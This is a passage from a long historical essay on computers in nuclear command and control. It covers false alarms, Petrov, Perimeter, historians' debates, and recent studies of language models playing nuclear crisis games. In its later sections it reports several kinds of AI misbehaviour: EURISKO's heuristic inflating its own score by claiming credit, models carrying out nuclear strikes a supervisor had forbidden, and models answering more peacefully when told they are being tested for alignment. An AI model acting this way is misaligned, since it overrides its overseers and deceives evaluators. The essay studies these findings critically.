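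In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, Congress's auditors at GAO found problems beyond the chip, which they blamed on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. About four years after the false alarms, GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They were probably right about those days, since officers checked the sensors and took only steps they could reverse. But Scott Sagan, who also worried about errors during a political crisis, pointed out that these errors might have coincided with a Soviet missile test. The Soviet launches in March showed that this was possible. Hart and Goldwater worried instead that stray data before a real attack might confuse the officers who had to recognise it.

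A famous story about Brzezinski probably describes the 3 June alarm. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recalled Brzezinski saying that Odom called him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems had detected nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, and Gates's explanation, a misplaced exercise tape, suggests the same date. But the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and SAC's displays of 200 and 2,020 missiles add up to 2,220, close to the number in the story. Kimball also gives the June date. Gates may have combined the two incidents.

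### Petrov's night

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported the launch of a missile from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. He also admitted he had not been certain. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

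Most of this comes from Petrov's interviews and the recollections of other officers, because the Soviet investigation remains secret. Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report to higher headquarters, where other officers and political leaders would have had to act. He did not control any missiles. The popular version overstates his role. For example, The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

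*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a network of ground radars as well as satellites. The radars would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, and that night they found none. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the radars to confirm it.

Petrov's decision still mattered. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a secret American review later concluded that relations in 1983 might have been on "a hair trigger". If he had confirmed the warning, frightened Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide whether to fire, though nobody can know whether they would have done so.

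### Borning and the limits of testing

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, used failures like these to argue against relying on computers for a decision to launch. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) he pointed out that a system could still fail after its bad chips were replaced, because the people who write a program's specification may not foresee a situation such as the Moon rising in front of a radar. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would not solve this problem, since it cannot show that the specification covers everything that might happen.

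No one could test the whole system under the conditions of a nuclear war. Simulations help, but their designers can include only events they have thought of. Borning also worried about interactions between the two countries' forces, since one side might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

Peacetime experience can prove little about how rarely a warning system will falsely report an attack. If false reports occur at random and at a constant rate, engineers would need about 300 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that they occur less than once a century on average. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the system, and NORAD kept changing its computers and programs.

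Supporters of launch on warning reasonably argued that the option could deter an attack even if no president ever used it, because a Soviet planner could not count on finding the American missiles still in their silos. They also argued that people would check the computers, as they had in 1979 and 1980. But people needed time to compare sources, and the option was attractive because there might be so little time. Submarines at sea offered a safer way to make retaliation likely, because they did not have to fire before the first warhead landed.

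### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, which reportedly entered service in 1985. The best-known account is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet weapons. Together with other recollections, it suggests the following sequence:

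1. During a crisis, the leadership activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, reportedly including light, radiation and shocks in the ground and air. The system also checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
3. If explosions had occurred and contact was lost, a few officers in a deep underground bunker could act.
4. They launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and sent launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

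Russia has not released the documents needed to check this, so the exact conditions and whether the crew could refuse remain uncertain. Perimeter was only one precaution. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on Russian nuclear command, describes other crisis measures, such as dispersing mobile missiles and activating reserve command centres.

Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles, said after the Cold War that he had helped design a version of Perimeter with no crew, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Former officials have suggested that Soviet leaders were unwilling to let a machine give the final order. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on memories rather than a record of the decision.

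Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page by radio hobbyists, summarises his argument. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. This is a good reason to prefer Perimeter to launching on warning, but the page is wrong to claim that it eliminated the risk of a mistaken launch, because a leader who did not trust Perimeter could still fire at once. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left the launch order to a few people and relied on so much automation.

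### Perimeter and Kahn's machine

| | Kahn's Doomsday Machine | Perimeter, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| When it operates | All the time | After leaders activate it in a crisis |
| Trigger | Five nuclear explosions over the country | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders |
| Final decision | Computer | A few officers in a bunker |
| Result | The death of everyone on Earth | A launch of the surviving nuclear missiles |
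| What must survive an attack | A deeply buried device | The bunker, the command rockets and enough missiles |
| Publicity | The enemy has to know about it | Secret throughout the Soviet period |

Perimeter was therefore much closer to Eisenhower's advance instructions than to Kahn's machine. On paper it was stricter than the Atlantic commander's order, because it required explosions as well as a loss of communications. But its crew might not have been able to tell who had caused the explosions. An attack on Moscow by a third country, for example, could have met both conditions and led to a launch against the United States.

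Keeping Perimeter secret made it less effective as a deterrent. Suppose an American planner believed that destroying the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation six times out of ten, when Perimeter had reduced the chance to one in ten. The planner would have had much less reason to recommend an attack if he had known the true figure. Without it, he might have recommended one, and the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated.

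The Soviet government may have feared that publicity would help the United States find and destroy the bunker or jam the rockets' transmissions. If Yarynich was right about its purpose, Perimeter could also reassure Soviet leaders without anyone in Washington knowing of it. Blair described the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

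## How historians have explained the computer's place in nuclear command, 1983–2026

Historians of Perimeter still rely heavily on interviews, but by the early 1980s American archives had released enough papers from the 1940s and 1950s for historians to compare public nuclear policy with the plans behind it. David Rosenberg wrote in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the history of early American nuclear policy was "beginning to be rewritten". Historians have since disagreed about how much computers had to do with that policy. Some treat computers as part of a wider attempt to control war from a single centre, while Rosenberg gave more weight to the armed services and their target lists.

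### The closed world

Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, made the best-known case for the computer's importance. In *The Closed World* (1996) he connected containment, the American policy of stopping the spread of communism, with SAGE, RAND's nuclear studies and the electronic weapons of the Vietnam War. He took the term "closed world" from literary criticism, where it describes plays set in a confined place such as a castle under siege. He applied it to the Cold War, in which the setting was the whole globe and American leaders thought they could watch and manage everything in it.

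Computers helped create this outlook by making it practical to run very large military systems from one place and by making such control look attractive. Edwards (1995) wrote in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* that computers represented "total oversight" and technical solutions to complex problems. The critic Lewis Mumford had anticipated the idea in the 1960s with his "megamachine", which, as Hong explains, combined technology with bureaucracy and had no place for disobedient people.

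Edwards's main example was Igloo White, an Air Force operation that ran from 1967 to 1972. Aircraft scattered thousands of sensors, disguised as twigs and animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When the sensors detected engine noise or body heat, computers in Thailand calculated where the target was going and radioed its position to jets. The computers could also release the bombs. The process usually took no more than five minutes, and most of the Americans involved never saw what they were bombing.

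The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year. Even by its own count, each truck cost well over $100,000 to destroy. A 1971 Senate report pointed out that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy thought North Vietnam had.

Igloo White is good evidence that commanders could mistake a computer's picture of a war for what was happening on the ground. But Edwards also relied on films and novels, which are better evidence of how Americans imagined computers than of how officers used them.

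Edwards's account of SAGE's origins is better supported. On the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, he traces the system to academic scientists and engineers rather than to military needs, although the military paid for it. This fits the record well, since George Valley pressed for the system and General Vandenberg resisted the expense. In a passage from his book that the podcast The Cache Flush quotes, Edwards wrote that civilians usually did more than military planners to push computers into military work.

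### Feedback and overload

Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of international relations, explains many of the same systems through cybernetics, building on a distinction between command and control. In older wars, a general commanded by setting up the battle and giving orders, but could then do little to change the result. Control requires information to come back from the battle so that the general can correct the orders during the fighting. Nuclear weapons made control seem essential because leaders had very little time and a great deal to lose from a mistake.

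Bousquet argues that the method failed in Vietnam because it required too much information. If every unit has to coordinate with every other, ten units need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. The US Army built the most elaborate signals network any army had yet had, but reports of enemy positions often arrived too late to be useful. Soldiers in the field often knew better than their superiors how badly the war was going, even though headquarters had plenty of statistics.

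Bousquet accepts that the United States lost in Vietnam for many other reasons, and that centralised control worked well against Iraq's equally centralised army in 1991. This makes the war an uncertain guide to nuclear war. Guerrillas moved and hid, whereas most targets in SIOP-62 were fixed installations that planners had listed months ahead. A president facing a missile attack was also more likely to have too little information than too much.

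### An enemy who calculates

Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, looked for the origins of cybernetics in Wiener's wartime work, as he explained in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview about his 1994 article. Anti-aircraft shells took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so Wiener designed a machine to predict a pilot's next movements from his recent ones. Since Wiener could not question the pilot, he treated the pilot and aircraft as a single device whose inner workings did not matter. He then analysed the gunner in the same way.

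For Galison, this was a new picture of the enemy. Wartime propaganda had often portrayed the Japanese as subhuman, and bomber crews hardly thought about the people far below them. Wiener's enemy was intelligent, mechanical and rather like oneself. Galison argued that imagining an enemy this way also changes the people who do it. After studying the damage their bombs had done to German and Japanese cities, Americans began to map their own cities as targets and to plan to spread out homes and factories.

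The argument helps to explain why so many Cold War models gave both sides the same kind of reasoning, but it explains less about how anyone built or used nuclear command systems. Wiener's predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and he refused military work after the war. He also found that data from one pilot were a poor guide to another. SAGE's trainers apparently did not take this into account, since they used recordings of American aircraft to prepare for Soviet raids.

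### Rules in place of judgement

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013) focus more on ideas about thinking than on machines. They argue that American social scientists after 1945 came to define rationality as following rules so exact that a computer could apply them. This reversed the nineteenth-century view that reason required judgement and that mechanical calculation was a job for poorly paid clerks.

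One of their examples is Merrill Flood, a RAND mathematician who in about 1952 asked his three teenage children to bid for a babysitting job. The lowest bid would win, but he let them cooperate and share a higher payment. After a week they had not agreed, and one won with a bid of 90 cents. Flood calculated that this was irrational and compared it with the failure of nations at war to split the difference.

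Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that these thinkers disagreed about a great deal. Schelling, for instance, doubted that zero-sum games were much use for strategy. But the thinkers all assumed that a finite set of rules could capture rational behaviour.

Reviewing the book in *The historical contingency of rationality*, van Dongen (2014) praised this history but thought it left largely unexplained why the idea became so popular and why people expected it to work in war rooms when it had so few practical successes. He suggested, only as a hypothesis, that officials may simply have liked the idea's conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear knowledge and lost his access to political leaders, while von Neumann recommended long-range missiles and remained welcome.

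His doubt about practical use is justified. Nuclear strategists used little game theory, and the staff in Omaha replaced some of the computer's results with their own judgement. The planners' talk of objective procedure shows that they valued appearing to follow rules, but it is weaker evidence that rules determined the plan.

Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) better explains why the appearance mattered. A reviewer for Times Higher Education, in *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005), found the book thoroughly researched and much more readable than Kahn's own. A general's combat experience counted for less than usual in planning a nuclear war. Alain Enthoven, who moved from RAND to the Pentagon, once told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Simulations gave civilians like Enthoven a substitute for experience. One war-gamer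 wanted them to produce "synthetic battlefield facts" as data from the Second World War and Korea grew old. If other analysts then used those facts in their own models, guesses could be mistaken for evidence.

### Why advisers overlooked software

Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) examines the debate over ballistic missile defence to explain why experts took so long to recognise that computers might fail. It draws on new documents and interviews. Government science advisers in the 1950s knew that such a defence would need fast computers, but most approached the problem through physics, which gave them accepted ways to analyse radars and missiles but not large programs. They therefore assessed the parts they understood. Advisers could speak with authority about the risk of catastrophic failure in complex software only after computing became a recognised science, decades later.

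By then the United States was arguing about the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a national missile defence based partly in space. Cimbala (2014), reviewing the book, notes that neither physicists nor computer scientists agreed among themselves about missile defence. He picks out Slayton's idea of "arbitrary complexity", which is that software has to keep up with changing threats, institutions and expectations, while the laws of physics stay the same. A defence may therefore have a harder computing problem even if it faces fewer missiles than before.

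Slayton's account fits Alan Borning's warnings of 1987, but it fits the 1961 Minuteman review less well. In that review, Fletcher's committee warned about overlooked faults, so some engineers evidently understood the problem long before computer science had much prestige. But their report was secret, so it could contribute little to the public debate.

### Target lists and rival services

Computers play little part in Rosenberg's explanation of nuclear planning. His paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994) begins with NSC 30, a 1948 policy that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president but gave the armed forces almost complete freedom to plan. From then until 1974, he writes, the United States had no detailed national policy on how to use nuclear weapons.

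In 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave the highest priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. By 1955 planners had identified about 960 airfields as possible targets. Better intelligence kept revealing more targets, which justified more weapons. The American stockpile grew from 2,280 weapons in 1955 to more than 23,000 in 1961.

The habit of attacking everything at once was just as old. In the spring of 1948 SAC had only 35 bombers able to carry atomic bombs and knew little about Soviet defences, so it planned a single mass attack to overwhelm them. This made sense for a small force, but SAC kept the method after it had grown to about 1,200 bombers. Rosenberg called SIOP-62 "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the inflexible German war plan of 1914. SIOP-62's main fault therefore predated the computers that helped to produce the plan.

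Other work supports parts of this account. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, describes a captain's notes on a briefing by General LeMay, then head of SAC. According to the notes, the planned attack would leave Russia a "smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls that the Air Force chose to ask for a single war plan and set aside the more contentious question of who would command the forces. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) includes research by Lynn Eden, who attributes the planners' neglect of fire damage to their habit of thinking about destruction in terms of blast.

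Historians who agree that bureaucracy mattered still judge the officers differently. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing a Review of Kaplan and Another Kaplan* contrasts Fred Kaplan's cynical view of the Air Force with Edward Kaplan's more sympathetic one.

Rosenberg's evidence also shows that Eisenhower, as well as the services, was responsible for part of the plan's excess. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed striking enemy forces first and reserving unrestricted attacks for retaliation. Eisenhower preferred to keep the existing, looser wording. He believed that a more terrible war would be easier to deter, and he knew that limits on American weapons would help his Democratic critics.

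### Did computers centralise control?

These accounts partly answer different questions, but they conflict over whether computers centralized control of nuclear forces. By about 1962, computers had done so for some tasks but not others.

| Task | Who did it | What computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Officers in SAGE direction centres | Tracked aircraft and guided weapons |
| Missile warning | NORAD, which shared its displays with SAC and the Pentagon | Predicted where missiles would land |
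| Target planning | The joint staff near Omaha | Grouped targets and checked timing |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The president, or certain commanders in stated emergencies | Nothing |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with Edwards. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority because a system with only one centre could fail if an enemy destroyed that centre. SAC's own historians similarly expected an attack to degrade or destroy the central control that a selective response under SIOP-63 required. Burr concludes that commanders would then have had to improvise.

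A defender of the thesis could reply that Washington wrote the instructions and intended most of them for use if communications failed. That reply holds for retaliation, but air-defence commanders could fire without first losing contact.

The war plans are better evidence for centralisation, although in Omaha rather than the White House. SIOP-62 brought thousands of weapons into one schedule and gave the president few options. Even after a year's work on more gradual plans for a war over Berlin, Kennedy interrupted a briefing in August 1962 to say he supposed there would be "no choice but to use nuclear weapons" in a European war.

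Presidents had much tighter control over conventional bombing than over the nuclear plan. In Vietnam, McNamara's office specified targets, acceptable weather and even the minimum training of pilots, and Johnson helped choose targets. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, according to Burr, and they became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes the 1974 directive in which civilian officials told commanders to develop such options. Communications technology had made detailed control possible years earlier, so the delay supports Rosenberg's emphasis on military planning and weak political guidance.

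SAGE is a less decisive test of the thesis. It was becoming outdated before the Air Force finished it, which seems to count against treating it as the foundation of a system of total control. One answer is that SAGE mattered more as a model for later systems than as a defence. This has some support, since the Pentagon began work in 1962 on a network to link American forces around the world. But if SAGE confirms the thesis whether or not it could stop bombers, its performance cannot test the thesis. A better test is whether later systems were as centralised as their designers wanted.

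The false alarm of November 1979 suggests that they were not, because SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's warning against data they received directly from some of the sensors. The idea of a closed world describes what many designers and officials wanted well, but it is a poor description of who could start a nuclear war.

### What declassification changed

Edwards published his book before the government released the main documents on advance authority in 1998 and 2001. Rosenberg had already described the policy in 1994, when many of the details were still secret. He cited a source who said the most senior commanders could pass their authority to the officers in charge of corps, fleets and air forces. The released papers show that Eisenhower came to insist on approving any such delegation himself.

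In 2007 the Pentagon released much of the material in the histories of SIOP-62 and SIOP-63 on how the staff built the plans, but withheld the definition of a pre-emptive attack. Two years later an appeals panel released the definition, which was a launch in response to "unequivocal strategic warning" that the Soviet Union or China was about to attack. Former Soviet officials said in interviews that they had feared an American first strike and had wanted a pre-emptive option of their own. Together these sources support Schelling's model of mutual fear better than any evidence he could have offered in 1958.

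The evidence still comes mostly from the United States. Bousquet concentrated on that country partly because Soviet secrecy made a similar study of the Soviet Union so difficult, and most of the other accounts also lean towards the American side. American records have gaps too. When Burr reviewed the releases in 2009, 47 years after SIOP-63 took effect, the plan's total number of aim points was still secret. He called the reason "a puzzle".

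## Programs that played war games: tests of the warning, 1981–2026

None of the military computers in the declassified record learned from war games in the way Wiener feared. EURISKO, a program outside the armed forces, did so in 1981, when Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, entered it in a tournament of the game Traveller. Players designed fleets of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits and then fought each other.

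*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program prepared. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game, many of them weapons or defences, each with a number for its worth. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted the numbers after each result. The number for energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because armour stopped them easily. The program fought about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat read the results each morning, removed mistakes and encouraged promising ideas. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent.

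Most of the human players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had outlasted the rest of its fleet. In its first battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. Most of EURISKO's opponents surrendered within minutes.

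Gaps in the rules helped EURISKO. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the next season, Housman (1982) complains that missiles weighed nothing, that launchers reloaded forever and that some ships were statistically impossible to hit. He does not mention EURISKO, but he writes that "rocks" had won the year's tournaments instead of sleek warships, so some human players may have found the same gaps.

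The draft also proposed choosing the winner by comparing the share of its value that each fleet had lost. If the ships within each fleet cost about the same, EURISKO would still have won its first battle, with losses of 52 per cent against its opponent's 95. The draft charged a million credits for each crew loss on a ship that still worked, but counted only the price of the ship if it was destroyed. An admiral could therefore sacrifice fifty ships without any charge for the people on board. This omission is harmless in a game, but Wiener thought that omissions of this kind could be fatal in a war plan.

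The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again because some of its earlier lessons were general enough to apply under the new rules. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he withdrew. This is some evidence against relying on people to correct a bad game after each surprise, although war planners would have more time and a much better reason to be thorough.

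EURISKO's play in these tournaments served Lenat's purpose, because he wanted to win. One of its own rules of thumb is a better example of a score rising without serving its purpose. A rule's worth was supposed to rise when it made valuable discoveries. Lenat noticed that this rule's worth kept rising, but the rule was only searching for the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator. Samuel had described a similar failure in a footnote about his checkers program, but only as a possibility.

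### Language models as national leaders

Later tests used large language models. Developers train these programs mainly to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models as leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the leaders could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated to a statistically significant degree early on. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of 12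 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. They led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. A turn went like this:

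1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne adapted them from a ladder of 44 steps that Herman Kahn had published in 1965.
3. Both actions took effect at once. The side that had gone higher up the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap. Threats against cities earned much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon.
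4. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.
5. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached five points. Otherwise the side with more territory at the end won.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. Payne's paper also gives 95 per cent for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signals and threats, which are much less serious than tactical use.

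| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic attack, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, when accidents pushed its choices up from lower steps. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

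Payne had no results from human players to compare with these. The closest comparison is a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. They found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models.

The scoring in Payne's game probably explains some of the escalation. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Destroyed cities did not count against the side that destroyed them, much as in the imaginary war game, which did not score cities. The game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. In two games, one side won outright with a nuclear strike on the last possible turn.

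### Score, learned text or prompt

A language model might escalate because it pursues the score literally, because it imitates the strategic writing in its training text, or because its prompt, the written instructions for the game, encourages escalation. These causes can work together, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 was simply maximising its score. A model playing only for territory should escalate as far as it can. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them, even though attacking would have gained more. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, largely because it held back.

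Touchent (2026) found behaviour that looks much more literal in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models each advised a country on the last move of a game. They were told that the country's leaders expected to win, that the opponent had no nuclear weapons and that a launch would bring immediate victory. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 of their English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Under the rules, a launch removed any remaining uncertainty and carried no penalty.

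One possible explanation for the models' escalation is that they imitate their training text. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's view that this text is full of coercion and deterrence theory and has comparatively little about de-escalation. Payne's models did reason about escalation ladders, rungs and credibility in the manner of Kahn and Schelling, although their prompts explained almost none of the theory.

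Touchent has the best evidence that training text affects a model's decisions. When an English prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, its launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent, though the rules and rewards were identical. In Japanese the model often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, which the prompt never mentioned, so training text can apparently restrain a model as well as encourage it. But these rates change easily. When the prompt did not specify a language for reasoning, the same model launched in only 40 per cent of its English runs.

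Some of Payne's prompts strongly encouraged escalation. In one, he told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, he acknowledged the taboo on nuclear weapons but told them that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. However, the prompt did not fully determine how a model behaved. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini reached all-out war by the fourth turn, while Claude wrote in its reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong and began by choosing to return its forces to their starting positions.

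League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own goals. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. They suspect that a game's objectives matter more than the model's disposition. They admit that a few runs of each version cannot prove this, particularly because their players could write any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list.

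### One model in three tests

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the opponent and the score. They asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 situations, 76 of which were crises that might escalate. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and to make nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

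GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as in Payne's and Touchent's, so its results can be set side by side.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single choice, with no score or opponent | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Contest for territory over as many as 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Contest for territory with 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
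| Touchent, already winning | Single choice, with orders to win and no possible retaliation | 100% of English runs |

The top two rows differ less than they seem to, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had a 1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 20 per cent of such games. But the games with a deadline lasted only about 11 turns, and even a 90 per cent chance of nuclear use per game would require a chance of about 19 per cent on each turn.

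The same model therefore looked cautious or reckless depending on the game. This is good evidence that rules and prompts matter a great deal, but it does not show which matters more. Payne emphasises time pressure, but concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and these included his most alarming prompts. None of these studies tested rules and prompts separately. A better experiment would deduct points for destroyed cities while keeping the prompts' wording the same, then change the wording while keeping the scoring the same.

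When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. The models chose those options 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States and 31 per cent when advising North Korea. Each crisis question was asked five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of them. The study had no human answers for comparison.

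### The newest models, and a sentence about testing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used the newest models of any of these studies. The 20 models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each rated, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost, but did not mention nuclear weapons or set up a game against an opponent.

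The average rating over 12,800 answers was 20.7 when the prompt did not mention a test and 7.3 when it began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The rating fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it, mainly because the chance of success then had less effect. A model that seems peaceful in an obvious safety test may therefore be less peaceful elsewhere. This matters because armed forces have begun to use language models.

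### How far this tests Wiener's argument

Wiener's machine was supposed to learn its policy by playing the war game. EURISKO and Samuel's checkers program did learn by playing, but the language models had learned mostly from text. Payne's models could refer back to earlier turns of the same game, but nobody trained them on the results. These studies therefore test how a program trained on a great deal of writing about war responds to a badly scored game, not what it would learn by playing 10,000 times for points.

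EURISKO knew nothing about war except what Lenat put in and what won battles, so it had no reason to spare anyone. A language model may show a human reluctance that the scoring leaves out, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it declined a free victory. Training the same model on the score might gradually remove that reluctance, which would be much closer to the danger Wiener described.

### Objections to the simulations

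Payne anticipated the objection that Cold War characters and weapons had prompted the models to act out the Cold War. He replied that a familiar setting lets them use what they know, that each model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently in identical circumstances. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting determined everything, but the setting could have made all three models more willing to use nuclear weapons and still left large differences between them. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

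Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. This is a strong objection to using models instead of human players to predict what governments will do. It is a weaker objection to studies of the models themselves, because an officer who asks a model for advice will get the model's answer, even if a person would answer differently.

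Matlin (2026), in *Position*, worries more about the umpire. A language model that determines what happens after each move can escalate the war through its description of events, whatever the players intended. This objection applies to Rivera and colleagues' simulations, in which a model described the consequences, but hardly to Payne's, in which fixed formulas determined how territory changed hands. Matlin thinks no war game that relies on language models should inform military planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, he would use open-ended games only to look for faults in models that might influence decisions.

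League and Dawson point out a related flaw in human war games, which give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. Some of the nuclear use in Payne's games may therefore come from the game setting itself. Measuring how much would require experienced people to play the same 21 games with the same prompts, deadlines and scoring.

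## The rule of human control over nuclear and autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and several governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase comes from engineering, where the signal in such a feedback loop has to pass through a person before anything happens. Nuclear commands worked like this for decades before governments made it a general rule. A SAGE computer could guide an interceptor only after an officer had committed it, and Perimeter, on most accounts, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. After 2012 governments wrote versions of this practice into rules for autonomous weapons, then for nuclear decisions, and finally for civilian software.

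### Directive 3000.09

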